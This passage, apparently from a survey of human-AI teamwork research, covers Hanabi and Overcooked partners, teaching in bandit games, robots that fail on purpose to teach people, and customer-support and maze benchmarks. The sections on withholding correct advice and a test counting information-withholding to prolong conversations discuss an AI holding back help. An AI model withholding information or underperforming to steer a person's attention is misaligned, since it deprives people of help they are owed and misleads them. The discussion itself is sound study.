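| Simulated people with each other | 22.76 | 20.86 |

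Off-belief learning came first in the two-player game without using any human data. People had rated the same kind of agent highly, so a partner can both score well and get good ratings. Carroll's method came second with the small set of recordings. When Dizdarević and colleagues gave it all of them, it reached 22.59, almost as high as the simulated people scored with each other, so it was limited here mainly by too little data.

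Fictitious Co-Play did much worse in Hanabi than it had in Overcooked. An Overcooked player can see a partner heading for a pot and go elsewhere, but a Hanabi player who misreads a hint may lose a card that the team cannot replace. Practising with many partners may not help much unless some of them use hints roughly as people do.

DeepSeek-R1, a language model from early 2025 with no special training in Hanabi, scored zero in at least half of its two-player games, though it played only 100 test games in each setting. It is far behind the language models of late 2026, so its scores are a poor guide to what current models could do.

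The simulated people are strong players who follow the website's shared conventions. In the two-player recordings available to research teams, people averaged 23.37 points out of 25. The challenge therefore tests whether an agent can join a skilled group, not whether it can help a beginner. Dizdarević and colleagues checked that the simulated people played like the people in the recordings, but had not yet tested them in games with real people.

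### When the person wants something other than points

Overcooked and Hanabi agents usually train for a high team score, but a person may have other preferences, such as which job to do. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives simulated partners such preferences. For example, one partner might gain 5 extra points for picking up an onion, while another might lose 5. An agent that trains with many of these partners learns to work with people who don't simply maximise the score.

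In the user study for *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans*, people first played however they liked and then tried to score as many points as possible. In the free stage, they consistently preferred the agent that had trained with varied preferences. The researchers point out that people who are told to aim for a high score may adapt to the AI's strategy. Participants in Strouse's study earned 10 cents for every soup, which may also have encouraged them to go along with their partner.

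Gao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Human Experience in Human-Agent Collaboration*, trained agents directly to benefit the person they play with. They used Honor of Kings, a game in which two teams of five fight each other. Each player controls a hero with its own skills, but the agents and people have the same information and controls. In a survey, players said that besides winning, they cared about goals such as a high personal rating, memorable moments and collecting resources.

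The obvious approach is to train the agent to maximise

V + α × V_H,

where V is the team's expected reward, V_H is the person's expected reward for their own goals, and α sets how much the person's goals count. The trouble is that the agent then gets credit for things the person would have achieved anyway. Gao and colleagues therefore estimate how well the person would do with the original agent, and credit the new agent only with the difference, which they call the human gain.

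Suppose a person would collect 3 coins with the original agent. If the new agent ignores the person, who still collects 3, the human gain is 3 − 3 = 0. If it protects the person, who then collects 5, the gain is 2. If it takes most of the coins and leaves the person with 1, the gain is −2. The training counts only positive human gains, and encourages actions that help more than the average helpful action. Human gain resembles augmentation, except that the baseline is the person playing with the original agent instead of alone.

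Training the agents only to help the person made them somewhat worse at winning, so Gao and colleagues also had them play some training games in teams without a person.

They tested the result with 30 experienced players, half from the top 1% and half from the top 30%. Each played on a team with four agents against a fixed opposing team. With the new agents, the less skilled group came closer to the more skilled group in achieving personal goals. Most participants were satisfied with the agents and felt they made the game more enjoyable.

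Even the players in the weaker group were fairly good, so the experiment does not show how the agents would work with beginners. Personal ratings and memorable moments are also unusual goals, because an agent can sometimes provide them by giving up an opportunity it would have used better itself. This makes sense in a game played for fun, but a surgical robot should not leave a difficult step to the surgeon just to make the operation more satisfying.

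### What the person thinks the AI is doing

Agents that predict a person's habits can still plan poorly if the person changes plans after watching the agent. *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention* (Yu, Kasumba and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two partners who need both a hydrant and a fire extinguisher to put out a fire. They cannot talk, and the person is closer to the hydrant. An agent that expects the person to take the nearest tool will make a long trip to the extinguisher. But if the person is watching, the agent can save time by heading for the hydrant, because the person will then fetch the extinguisher.

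To plan this way, the agent needs a model of how people interpret its movements. Yu and colleagues first trained a program to imitate how people move toward a known goal. They then assumed that a person watching the agent expects it to move the same way and to ignore its partner. In their model, the person updates the probability of each possible goal after each step, just as an agent updates the probabilities of partner types.

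Suppose the person thinks the hydrant and the extinguisher are equally likely to be the agent's goal. The agent steps left, which people do 60% of the time when going to the hydrant and 20% of the time when going to the extinguisher. The person now thinks the hydrant is 75% likely. After a second step with the same probabilities, this rises to 90%. An agent can use the same calculation to choose a route that makes its goal obvious early.

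Yu and colleagues tested these ideas in three experiments with about 1,000 people in total. In the teamwork experiment, a person and an agent moved around a 64-square grid with four goals. The person could reach two of the goals and the agent the other two, so in this game the partners had different options. They scored only if they reached goals of the same shape without colliding. Agents that took people's beliefs into account did significantly better than agents that predicted only people's behaviour, and better than Fictitious Co-Play.

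The method depends on the person paying attention and drawing the expected conclusion. If the person in the fire example doesn't look up, both partners will arrive at the hydrant and nobody will have the extinguisher. The same can happen if the person expects the agent to adapt to them, since the model assumes that people don't think that far ahead.

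## When should the better-informed partner give up immediate reward to teach the other?

In the fire example, the agent's most informative move was also its most useful one. Often, though, the stronger partner has to choose between informing its partner and getting the most immediate reward. The new can-collecting robot would bring back the most cans from the third beach, but the old robot cannot go there, so seeing the result would not help it choose where to go. If the new robot instead visits a beach that the old robot can also visit, it collects fewer cans, but the old robot sees the result and may choose better from then on.

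### A teacher with three options and a learner with two

Stone and Kraus treat this question as a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options with uncertain payoffs. A teacher and a learner take turns for a fixed number of rounds, and the teacher goes first. The teacher knows the average payoff of each of the three options and can choose any of them. The learner can choose only the two worse options and knows only the results so far. Both see every result but cannot otherwise communicate, and the team's reward is the sum of their payoffs.

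The learner first tries any option that nobody has tried yet. After that, it always chooses the option with the highest average so far, counting the teacher's results as well as its own. It never experiments, so one unlucky result can make it avoid a good option for a long time.

Suppose the best option gives an average reward of 10, the middle one 9 and the worst 5. The learner has seen one result from each of its two options, 6 from the middle one and 7 from the worst, so it is about to choose the worst. If the teacher takes the best option in the one remaining round, the team can expect 10 + 5 = 15.

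If the teacher chooses the middle option and gets more than 8, that option's average will rise above 7 and the learner will choose it too. If the chance of this is slightly more than half, the learner's expected payoff is more than 7, the midpoint between 5 and 9, and the team can expect more than 9 + 7 = 16. The teacher gives up 1 point for a chance that the learner gains 4, so teaching would raise the team's expected total with any chance above one in four.

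### Lessons that never pay

Choosing the worst option is always a mistake for the teacher, however the payoffs vary. A bad result might put the learner off that option, but the team would lose more reward than it gained. With one round left, the team can expect at most 5 + 9 = 14 if the teacher chooses the worst option, and at least 10 + 5 = 15 if the teacher chooses the best.

With more rounds left, the teacher can take the best option while it watches the learner's results. Once it has seen enough to work out what would have happened if it had started with the worst option, it can continue as it would have then. The team gets more turns on the best option and no extra turns on the worst. If the teacher never sees enough, it keeps taking the best option, and the team still does better.

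The teacher should also never demonstrate what the learner is about to do. Suppose the learner is about to choose the middle option. The teacher could demonstrate that option now, or take the best option twice while the learner gets the same information from its own next two choices. Waiting takes one round longer, so the team loses a round at the end, worth at most 10 + 9 = 19, but the teacher gains two turns on the best option, worth 20. The teacher also should not teach while the learner still has an untried option, because the learner will try it next without help.

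With three options, then, teaching can be worthwhile only when the learner is about to choose the worst option and the teacher demonstrates the middle one.

### The price of one lesson

The condition for teaching is simple when each option pays either 1 or 0. Let p\*, p₁ and p₂ be the chances that the best, middle and worst options pay 1. With one round left, the team's expected total is

- without teaching: p\* + p₂
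- with teaching: p₁ + p₁ × p₁ + (1 − p₁) × p₂

In the second line, the teacher earns p₁ on average. If its choice succeeds, the learner switches to the middle option and also earns p₁ on average. If it fails, the learner stays with the worst option. Teaching is better when

p\* − p₁ < p₁(p₁ − p₂).

The left side is what the teacher gives up. The right side is the chance that the lesson works multiplied by what the learner gains from it.

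With chances of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2, the teacher gives up 0.1 in expected reward for an expected gain of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The team's expected reward is 1.04 with teaching (0.6 + 0.36 + 0.08) and 0.90 without it (0.7 + 0.2).

Teaching also requires that one success be enough to change the learner's mind. Suppose the learner has seen the middle option succeed once in 3 tries and the worst option twice in 5. One more success would raise the middle option's average from 33% to 50%, above the worst option's 40%. But if the learner had seen the middle option succeed 10 times in 30 tries, one more success would raise its average only to 35%, and the teacher would give up 0.1 without changing the learner's choice. A learner with a long, misleading record is therefore harder to teach than one with a short record and the same average.

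### More rounds

With more rounds left, the teacher has to consider how each result would affect all later choices. Stone and Kraus do this with dynamic programming, working backwards from the last round. For that round, the program calculates the better choice for every record of successes and failures the learner might have by then. For each earlier round, it adds the immediate payoffs to the values already calculated for the round after it. The number of cases grows with the fifth power of the number of rounds, so doubling the rounds multiplies the computation by about 32.

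In one 15-round game, the program evaluated 81,600 cases and selected teaching in only 1,300 of them. The count includes many situations that would hardly ever come up, so it does not show that teaching is rarely useful in practice. Stone and Kraus found that not teaching was better in most cases, even in games where the teacher should begin by teaching.

One might expect teaching to become more worthwhile as the number of remaining rounds grows. Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2013), in *Teaching and Leading an Ad Hoc Teammate*, show that this is not always so. In their example, the chances of success are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.16, and the learner has seen one success in 3 tries of the middle option and two in 5 of the worst:

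| Rounds left | Best choice for the teacher |
|---|---|
| 1 | Take the best option |
| 2 | Teach |
| 3 or 4 | Take the best option |
| 5 to 16 | Teach |

With one round left, teaching gives up 0.1 in expected reward and gains only 0.096. With two rounds left, the team's expected reward is 1.354 with teaching and 1.32 without. With three rounds left, an untaught learner has about a 70% chance of failing twice in a row with the worst option. That would lower the option's average enough for the learner to switch by itself in the last round, so a lesson is less valuable. In longer games, the team has more rounds to benefit from an early lesson.

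If the learner has more than two options, the teacher may even demonstrate the learner's second-best option when the learner is about to choose its best. Stone and colleagues give an example in which the learner's third option loses a million points half the time, but the learner has only seen it return 0. A bad result from the best option could lead the learner to choose the third next. The teacher can prevent that by making the second-best option look better.

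### Leading a partner step by step

Stone and colleagues also studied partners who move at the same time. The weaker partner assumes that the stronger one will repeat its last action and chooses the best reply to it. In their example, the payoffs for each combination are:

| Stronger partner | Weaker partner plays 0 | Plays 1 | Plays 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plays 0 | 25 | 1 | 0 |
| Plays 1 | 10 | 30 | 10 |
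| Plays 2 | 0 | 33 | 40 |

Suppose the partners have settled on actions 0 and 0, which earn 25 per turn, although actions 2 and 2 would earn 40. If the stronger partner switches straight to 2, the next three turns earn 0, 40 and 40, for a total of 80. If it plays 1 for a turn before switching to 2, they earn 10, 33 and 40, for a total of 83. Staying with 0 would earn 75. The best sequence is easy to calculate when the weaker partner remembers only the last move. With a longer memory the problem becomes NP-hard, so no known method solves large cases efficiently.

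### Longer partnerships and messages

Partners often don't know how long they will work together. *Ad Hoc Teamwork Modeled with Multi-armed Bandits* (Barrett and Stone, 2011) extends the model to endless games where each round counts for less than the one before. The discount can represent the chance that the partnership ends after each round. The teacher should still never choose the worst option or the one the learner is about to choose, and teaching can still be worthwhile. But in the paper's example of worthwhile teaching, each round counts for only 5% as much as the previous one. That is close to a one-round game, so it gives little evidence of how often teaching would be worthwhile in a long partnership.

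A teacher that can send messages may not need to demonstrate anything. In *Communicating with Unknown Teammates* (Barrett, Agmon and colleagues, 2014), an agent that knows the payoffs joins an existing team. It can report its last result, report an option's average result or suggest an option, but each message reduces the team's reward. All members can choose every option, so the agent can also teach by choosing the best one, which earns it the most. The agent's planning program compares the reward lost by sending each message with the message's likely effect on the team, and stops sending messages when the loss is too large.

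A teacher that learns by trial and error can fail to help its student learn if its reward comes only from the task. *Learning to Teach in Cooperative Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives an example where such teachers advised high-reward actions that did not improve the student's own learning. Other rewards in that study measured how much the student learned from the advice.

### A robot that fails on purpose

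Unlike the old can-collecting robot, which has wrong beliefs about the beaches, a person may have wrong beliefs about the robot they work with. In *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues, 2017), a person and a robot arm clear a table together. The person puts cups in a blue bin, and the robot can pick up two bottles.

The robot has two limits that the person doesn't know about. It cannot tell where a green bin is, so when it reaches for a bottle it may knock the blue bin and its cups off the table. It also cannot lift the farther bottle while it is full of water. The person can prevent both problems by moving a bin and emptying the bottle. The team scores one point for each object that ends up in a bin:

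| Robot's action | Person clears the cups | Person also moves a bin | Person also moves a bin and empties the bottle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Picks up the nearest bottle | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Tries to pick up both bottles | 0 | 0 | 4 |

At first, the person only clears the cups, because nothing suggests that the robot will need help. When the robot fails, the person has a 90% chance of learning the right response to that particular action, but learns nothing about the others. The pair does the task three times. These assumptions give the following expected scores:

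| Robot's plan | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Nearest bottle every time | 1 | 2.8 | 2.98 | 6.78 |
| Both bottles every time | 0 | 3.6 | 3.96 | 7.56 |
| Nearest bottle once, then both | 1 | 0 | 3.6 | 4.6 |

The robot's best plan is to try for both bottles at once, although it knows that it will probably fail and the team will score nothing. The person learns both limits from the failure, with two rounds left to use that knowledge. If there were only two rounds in total, the best plan would be to do nothing, which scores 4 points, compared with 3.8 for trying for the nearest bottle and 3.6 for trying for both.

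How hard it is to find the best plan depends on when the person learns and what the robot can see of it. Nikolaidis and colleagues distinguish three cases:

- **The person learns from the robot's move.** They understand the problem before they act, and the score for that round shows the robot whether they did.
- **The person learns from the outcome, and the robot can check.** For example, it can ask what they would do next time.
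- **The person learns from the outcome, and the robot cannot check.** It finds out only when it repeats the action and sees how they respond.

If the robot knows what the person has learned, its best plan is to repeat an action until the end once the person knows how to respond to it. Anything better that was worth teaching later would have been worth teaching earlier, when there was more time to benefit. The planner therefore needs to consider each possible action only once per round.

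If the robot cannot check what the person has learned, each action may be untried, tried with an unknown effect, or certainly learned. Ten actions then give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations, and each extra action triples the number.

### What people learned from the failures

Nikolaidis and colleagues tested the plan with 60 people. They compared it with the last plan in the table, which was built on the assumption that people who learned anything from a failure would learn everything. Under that plan, the robot let people see it fail with the nearest bottle, then wrongly acted as if they knew about the water in the other one.

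Teams scored 42% more with the robot that tried for both bottles from the start when the robot could not check what people had learned, and 52% more when the experimenter asked them after each round. The expected scores above imply a 64% gain without checking. The actual gain was smaller, probably because some people emptied the farther bottle without having seen the robot fail with it, which raised scores with the other robot. Also, only 73% of people had learned the right response after one failure, not the 90% the model assumed. Everyone had learned it by the third round.

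Both robots failed in front of people, so the experiment shows that a robot's choice of failure matters. It does not show that failing on purpose is better than doing nothing, which would have guaranteed 6 points. Telling people about the robot's limits from the start could have been better still, because they could then have helped the team score 4 points in every round, or 12 in total. The experimenter also helped participants interpret the failure by telling them that the robot's motors had exceeded their limits and briefly explaining what that meant.

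### Failure and trust

A robot's failures can also change how much people trust it. In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018) had a robot clear three plastic bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. The person could step in whenever the robot reached for something, and the robot estimated the person's trust from how often they did.

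If the robot can move every object but the person doubts that it can, the robot should start with the bottles. Moving a bottle earns 1 point and moving the glass earns 3, but people are more likely to let the robot try when a mistake would do no harm. In tests with 201 people online and 20 with a real robot, people stepped in significantly less often when the robot started with the bottles than when it started with the glass.

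The best plan changes if the robot is likely to drop the glass and the person trusts it too much. A broken glass loses the team 9 points, while the team scores 0 if the person moves it, so the person should let the robot try only if its chance of success is above 75%. At 50%, letting it try loses 3 points on average. The robot loses the team 1 point each time it fails on purpose with a bottle, so one or two failures would be worthwhile if they made the person move the glass.

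Chen and colleagues considered having their robot arm give up immediate reward to teach its partner because the arm could not talk. A robot that can ask for help can show its limits while giving up less reward. In *When To Seek Help* (2024), a robot collecting objects could try alone or ask its human supervisor for help. The paper's estimates suggest that asking for help with difficult objects can raise people's trust in the robot.

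### Holding back correct advice

The stronger partner can also give up immediate reward by keeping quiet. A driver who gets collision warnings every time they park in their own garage may stop listening to warnings elsewhere. *When not to help* (Steyvers and Mayer, 2025) models when an AI adviser should withhold correct advice so that people keep paying attention to the adviser.

In the model, the AI is always right, and the person follows its advice with a probability that represents their engagement. Decisions are either familiar or unfamiliar. In the standard version, the person makes every familiar decision correctly without help but gets only 30% of the unfamiliar ones right. Engagement changes after each decision:

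- If the AI gives advice that the person didn't need, engagement falls by 30%.
- If advice prevents a mistake, or the person makes a mistake, engagement moves 30% of the way toward certainty.
- If the person decides correctly without advice, engagement stays the same.

Suppose the person starts fully engaged and receives five pieces of unnecessary advice. Their engagement falls to 0.7⁵, or about 17%. If the next decision is unfamiliar, they have only about a 42% chance of getting it right. If the AI had withheld that advice, they would still be fully engaged and would certainly get it right.

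In a single simulated run of 100 decisions, with the type of decision changing every 20 steps, people were right 91% of the time when the AI timed its advice best, 85% when it always gave advice and 77% when it never did. When the type changed at random, the figures were 86.6%, 83.6% and 65.1%, so the best timing gained only about 3 percentage points over constant advice.

In the standard version, withholding advice does no harm at first, because people need no help with familiar decisions. But even when people get 10% of these decisions wrong, the best policy still withholds advice on them, allowing some preventable mistakes now to prevent more later. When people get 20% wrong, the AI should always give advice. The model treats all mistakes as equally serious, so a warning system that followed it could give no warning before a rare but terrible accident.

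An AI system could also withhold information to keep people coming back. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test of undesirable behaviour in AI assistants, counts "deliberately withholding information that could be given at once" as a way of prolonging a conversation. An assistant that withheld information to protect a person's attention could fail this test too. The two kinds of withholding differ in whether the person makes better decisions as a result, which an observer may not be able to tell from the conversation alone.

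A partner can hold back effort as well as advice. *On Partially Controlled Multi-Agent Systems* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 1996) describes two agents that push a block, where each would rather leave the hard pushing to the other. The knowledgeable agent pushes gently until its partner has learned to push hard, then pushes hard too. These agents don't fully share a goal, but even with a willing partner, an agent that does all the work could prevent the other from learning to do its share.

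### Does the weaker partner learn as expected?

Each of these plans trades a guaranteed reward now for a benefit that depends on how the partner learns. In Stone and Kraus's model, the learner counts the teacher's results as its own. This makes sense when the payoff depends only on the option chosen, but it can fail when the partners have unequal skills. A new robot might collect 9 cans on a beach where the old one would find 4, and the old robot would then overestimate how many it could collect there.

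People might reasonably give less weight to results from a more skilled partner. In the example with chances of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2, the teacher gives up 0.1 in immediate reward for an expected gain of 0.24, so teaching is worthwhile only if the learner has at least a 42% chance of considering the result. Occasional experimenting by the learner matters much less. When Stone and Kraus had the learner choose at random 1% of the time, the totals in their first example stayed close to 16 and 15.

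Failing on purpose to teach a partner is worthwhile only if the partner learns quickly. Given the payoffs in the table-clearing task and three rounds of play, the robot's best plan is to try for both bottles only if the person has more than about a 63% chance of learning from each failure. The measured chance was 73%, not far above this threshold, among people on a university campus who had heard the problem explained. People who learned more slowly might do better with a robot that did nothing.

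The person must also draw the right conclusion from a failure. Nikolaidis and colleagues assume that people learn how to respond to one action, but someone who sees a robot drop a bin might decide it is bad at everything and stop letting it help. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that early failures damage trust much more than later ones. A failure is most useful as a lesson at the start, when trust is also easiest to lose, but the table-clearing model does not include trust.

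Steyvers and Mayer did not test their model with people, but a later experiment tested whether withholding advice makes people more receptive to it. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), 455 people each made eight financial decisions. Half of the participants always received advice from an AI. The other half were told in advance that the AI would advise only when this seemed useful, and it gave them no advice on two decisions chosen at random. Everyone received advice on the last two decisions, and the researchers measured how often people changed their answer to match it.

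| How people rated their own financial skill | Always advised | Sometimes not advised |
|---|---|---|
| Top 30% | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

Withholding advice made people who considered themselves skilled more receptive and tended to make the others slightly less so. The second group was about three times as large, so the two effects almost cancel out. Wolczynski and colleagues suggest that confident people tire of comparing the AI's advice with their own view, while less confident people find making the decisions tiring and want help.

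This supports part of the engagement model, but it doesn't test the model's main mechanism, in which engagement changes because people can tell whether they needed the advice. The AI withheld advice at random rather than when people could manage without it, and people never found out whether they had been right. The group that always received advice was also sometimes told to switch from one good answer to another, which may have made the AI seem less helpful.

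The better-informed partner can deal with this uncertainty by planning for several kinds of learner. Barrett and colleagues' program considered partners that follow past averages as well as partners that explore. The researchers also tested it with agents that students had designed without knowing about the program. These agents usually found the best option by themselves, so the researchers made that option do unusually badly in the first five rounds. Although the program's model of the students' agents was wrong, it helped the team by choosing its messages carefully.

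A robot can also check whether its partner is willing to learn before trying to teach them much. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot arm that a person steers with a joystick toward one of two bottles. The robot rates the other bottle as the better choice. It first moves straight ahead, between the two, and checks whether the person follows its lead or keeps steering toward their own choice. If they follow, it guides them to the better bottle, and if they insist, it goes to theirs. Teams did better with this robot than with one that always followed the person, and people trusted the two robots about equally. A robot that always went to the better bottle did best on the task, but people trusted it less.

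## Why do partners with different tools, information or ability fail to coordinate by talking?

The table-clearing robot failed on purpose because it couldn't tell its partner which bottle was too heavy. Partners who can talk don't need such demonstrations, but they can still fail to coordinate, for at least three reasons:

- **Reasoning.** Nobody works out what needs to be done.
- **Grounding.** The partners understand the same words differently. Grounding is the name for the exchanges by which partners make sure they mean the same thing.
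- **Deference.** The partners follow the one who is wrong, or neither takes the lead.

A more capable partner should help with the first problem, but it may not help with the other two.

### A repair by phone

In the phone-support tasks of Barres and colleagues, the support agent has 13 tools and the simulated customer has 30 others. Seven of the agent's tools look up information and six change something, such as a line's roaming setting. Half of the customer's tools check the phone and half change it. The customer uses a tool only when the agent asks, and does one thing at a time.

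In one task, a customer has no service because his phone is in airplane mode and its SIM card is loose. A successful repair went as follows:

1. The agent asked for the customer's details and found his account.
2. It asked whether airplane mode was on and whether the phone had any signal. The display showed that airplane mode was on and that the SIM card was invalid, but the customer mentioned only airplane mode and the missing signal.
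3. The agent asked him to turn airplane mode off. There was still no signal.
4. It asked him to check the SIM card, and he reported that the phone didn't recognise it.
5. It asked him to take the card out and put it back in, and the signal returned.

The customer could see both faults at step 2, but the agent could not see the phone's display and heard about the second fault only at step 4. The customer had answered the question he was asked and had no reason to think the SIM card mattered.

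The researchers also gave the same task to an agent that controlled the phone directly. It took the same four actions: checking the network, turning airplane mode off, checking the SIM card and reseating it. But it saw both faults as soon as it checked the network. The repair required much the same reasoning either way. The difference was that this agent didn't depend on someone else to choose which facts to pass on.

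### What the comparison isolates

Barres and colleagues compared three versions of the 114 phone tasks:

| Version | Must the agent work out the repair? | Must it guide a customer? |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Yes | Yes |
| Agent controls everything | Yes | No |
| Agent is given the solution | No | Yes |

In 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 solved 34% of the tasks in the normal version, 18 percentage points less than when it controlled everything. For o4-mini, another OpenAI model, the difference was 25 points. Both models also did better when they had the solution in advance, so reasoning as well as conversation lowered their scores. Reasoning mattered more in long repairs. When a repair took more than seven actions, both models almost always failed with a customer, but they also did worse working alone, and the gap between the two versions narrowed from 30 or 40 points to less than 20.

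The comparison doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of conversation. An agent that controlled everything also received a written summary of the problem and of what would count as success. The simulated customers also made mistakes, which made the task impossible to complete in 3 of the 50 phone conversations that the researchers checked. If that rate held throughout, it would explain about 6 points of the gap and leave most of it unexplained.

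### Phone support since 2025

The best models have now almost closed this gap. Artificial Analysis' *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark*, a public ranking, lists two models at 99.1% and a third at 98.8%, all working with a customer. A model that solves 99.1% of the tasks with a customer could gain at most 0.9 points by controlling everything itself. The newer scores appear to cover the same tasks as the older ones, since *MAD-OPD* (2026) reports that later corrections to the test changed its airline and retail tasks but not its phone tasks.

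Such high scores show that current models can guide a cooperative customer through a known set of repairs, though developers may have trained their models on similar tasks. The simulated customer is also an unusually good partner because its instructions forbid it to invent the result of an action, while real customers sometimes claim to have restarted a phone when they haven't.

Talking aloud is harder for agents than exchanging text. *τ-Voice* tests agents that listen and talk in real time on 278 customer-service tasks. With background noise and varied accents, they solved 26% to 38% of the tasks, which is 30% to 45% of what models achieved by text. The agent's own behaviour caused 79% to 90% of the failures. But Barres wrote in May 2026 that voice agents had taken about eight months to close most of the gap to text models that don't reason at length before they answer.

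Other customer-service tasks are still difficult for a different reason. In 2026, Sierra, the company behind these tests, added tasks in which an agent must search a large collection of company documents. The best score Sierra has reported is 37.4%, for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. When the tasks first came out, giving an agent the right documents in advance raised the best score only to about 40%. Most of the difficulty therefore seems to be in reasoning about what the documents imply for the customer.

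### Customers who know less

A support agent has to choose words that its partner understands. To test this, Barres and colleagues gave some simulated customers a personality. One was a 41-year-old office administrator who knew the basic settings, and another was a 64-year-old retired librarian who found technical terms confusing and worried that restarting the phone would delete family photos. Agents did better with the administrator. But customers with no personality were about as difficult as the librarian, or more so, which suggests that the scores depend on more than technical knowledge. The researchers acknowledge that their test doesn't properly model the gap between experts and novices.

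*Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) compares expert and novice customers in the airline and retail tasks. Agents succeeded about equally often with both but finished sooner with experts, who tended to give complete information. The difference shrank when GPT-5 played the customer, because its novices behaved more like experts. A strong model that pretends to know little may still understand instructions that would confuse a real beginner, who can fail even with the relevant information, as the simulated chess beginner did.

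Telling an agent what kind of customer to expect can lower its success rate. In *MM-tau-p²* (Purwar and Choudhary, 2026), agents helping novices with phone tasks did worse with a fixed description of the customer than with no description, or with one that a separate step kept rewriting from the customer's latest messages. This was true in both text and speech. The researchers suggest that a novice needs different help at different points in a repair, so a fixed description soon becomes misleading.

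Their scores are uncertain because language models judged the conversations. GPT-5 gave success rates up to 17 points higher than GPT-4.1 did, and each model sometimes gave opposite verdicts on similar conversations. The two models disagreed especially about whether an agent had succeeded when it correctly passed a locked SIM card problem on to a human colleague.

Real customers would make a better test than simulated ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) describes a version of 165 airline and retail tasks in which people replace the simulated customers while the agent and the scoring stay the same. But the customers in those tasks only provide information and have no controls of their own, so the agent never has to talk them through a repair.

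### One partner sees and the other moves

In many teams, both partners act throughout, unlike the customer in the phone tasks, who does nothing until asked. *Executing Instructions in Situated Collaborative Interactions* (Suhr et al., 2019) studies such a team with a game called CerealBar. Two players collect sets of three cards on a map, and the cards in a set must all differ in colour, shape and number of symbols. The leader sees the whole map, while the follower sees only what is in front of them but can move further on each turn.

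The leader writes instructions, and the follower carries them out but cannot write back. Since the follower moves further, it makes sense for the leader to send them for distant cards and pick up nearby ones. A leader with an unreliable follower can write simpler instructions or fetch more cards alone. The leader therefore has to judge both which jobs the follower can do and which route is shortest.

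One misunderstanding can lead to several more. Suppose the leader writes one instruction to go to the far side of the lake and a second to turn left and take the first card. If the follower stops on the near side, they may carry out the second instruction correctly and still take the wrong card. Suhr and colleagues therefore trained their follower program to recover when an earlier instruction had left it in the wrong place.

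Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, propose a method for designing people and robots that depend on each other. It has three requirements, which apply to both partners. The phone repair and the card game illustrate each one:

| Requirement | Meaning | Phone repair | CerealBar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observability | Partners can find out what they need to know about each other and the task | The agent learns about the SIM card only if the customer mentions it | The leader can see the follower, but the follower sees little of the map |
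| Predictability | Partners act regularly enough for each other to plan around | The agent needs to know that the customer will change only the setting it named | The leader can leave a distant card to the follower only if the follower is likely to fetch it |
| Directability | Partners can influence what each other does | The agent can request an action, and the customer can ask for clearer instructions | The leader can instruct the follower, but the follower cannot ask a question |

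Meeting one requirement doesn't guarantee the others. For example, a follower on a live video link would be easy to observe but might still go somewhere unexpected. The three requirements give designers a checklist, but not a measure of how much each one contributes to a team's performance.

There is some indirect evidence that predictability matters. *Experiential Reflective Learning for Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that stores lessons from its earlier attempts. The lessons raised its success rate in the airline and retail tasks but lowered it slightly in the phone tasks. On those tasks, the agent became more likely to succeed at least once in three attempts, but it no longer solved any task all three times. The paper suggests that the same advice works in one conversation and fails in another because the customer responds differently, but it does not test this explanation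 separately.

### Two halves of a maze

The partners in the phone tasks and in CerealBar have different jobs, so it is hard to tell whether a team fails because of the conversation or because one of the jobs is harder. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) gave both partners the same job and divided only the information. They tested 32 language models on 36-cell mazes, most with a shortest route of seven to nine steps.

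Each partner received a map with about half the cells hidden, and the two maps together showed the whole maze. The partners could move one cell at a time, and only after both had agreed on the move. They could describe the maze however they liked and had up to 50 messages to reach the goal. Another model then read the conversation and listed the agreed moves. The researchers checked these moves under many possible coordinate systems and used the most favourable reading, so choosing an unusual system did not hurt a pair's result as long as both partners used it.

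If a is the length of the shortest route from the start to the goal, and b is the distance still left at the end, the score is

(a − b) / a.

A pair that starts 8 steps from the goal and stops 2 steps away scores (8 − 2) / 8 = 0.75. If the same pair instead stops 10 steps away, it scores −0.25. Because the score measures progress, a pair can do fairly well without finishing. Two copies of GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, averaged 0.39 but reached the goal in only 1% of their mazes.

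Each model also solved mazes alone, once with the complete map and once with the two half-maps. About half the models were nearly perfect with the complete map, and about a third did significantly worse with the two halves. Nearly all did worse again when they worked with a copy of themselves. The copy had the same ability and the same possible moves, so this drop came from dividing the work between two partners. The comparison is slightly unfair, since a model working alone could review its answer before submitting it. But GPT-5 scored 0.99 with a copy of itself, so a pair could do the task.

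### The same words for different cells

In one conversation, two copies of xAI's Grok 3 identified cells by pairs of numbers. The first copy put the row first without explaining this, while the second put the column first. The first reported that (1, 2) was clear, referring to row 1, column 2. The second read this as row 2, column 1, where its own map showed a wall.

The start was at (1, 1) and the goal at (5, 5), which mean the same thing in either order, so the partners could agree on both without noticing the problem. The first partner had also wrongly described (2, 1) as clear, so the conversation contained a mistake about the map as well as a misunderstanding about the order of the coordinates. If the second partner only insisted that there was a wall, the first could check its map again and find nothing wrong with cell (1, 2).

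Davidson and colleagues scored grounding in 50 conversations from each of 53 pairings. The score reflected how well the partners agreed on the start and goal, shared their maps and combined them, and whether they did so early. Pairings with higher grounding scores tended to get further through the maze, with a correlation of 0.69.

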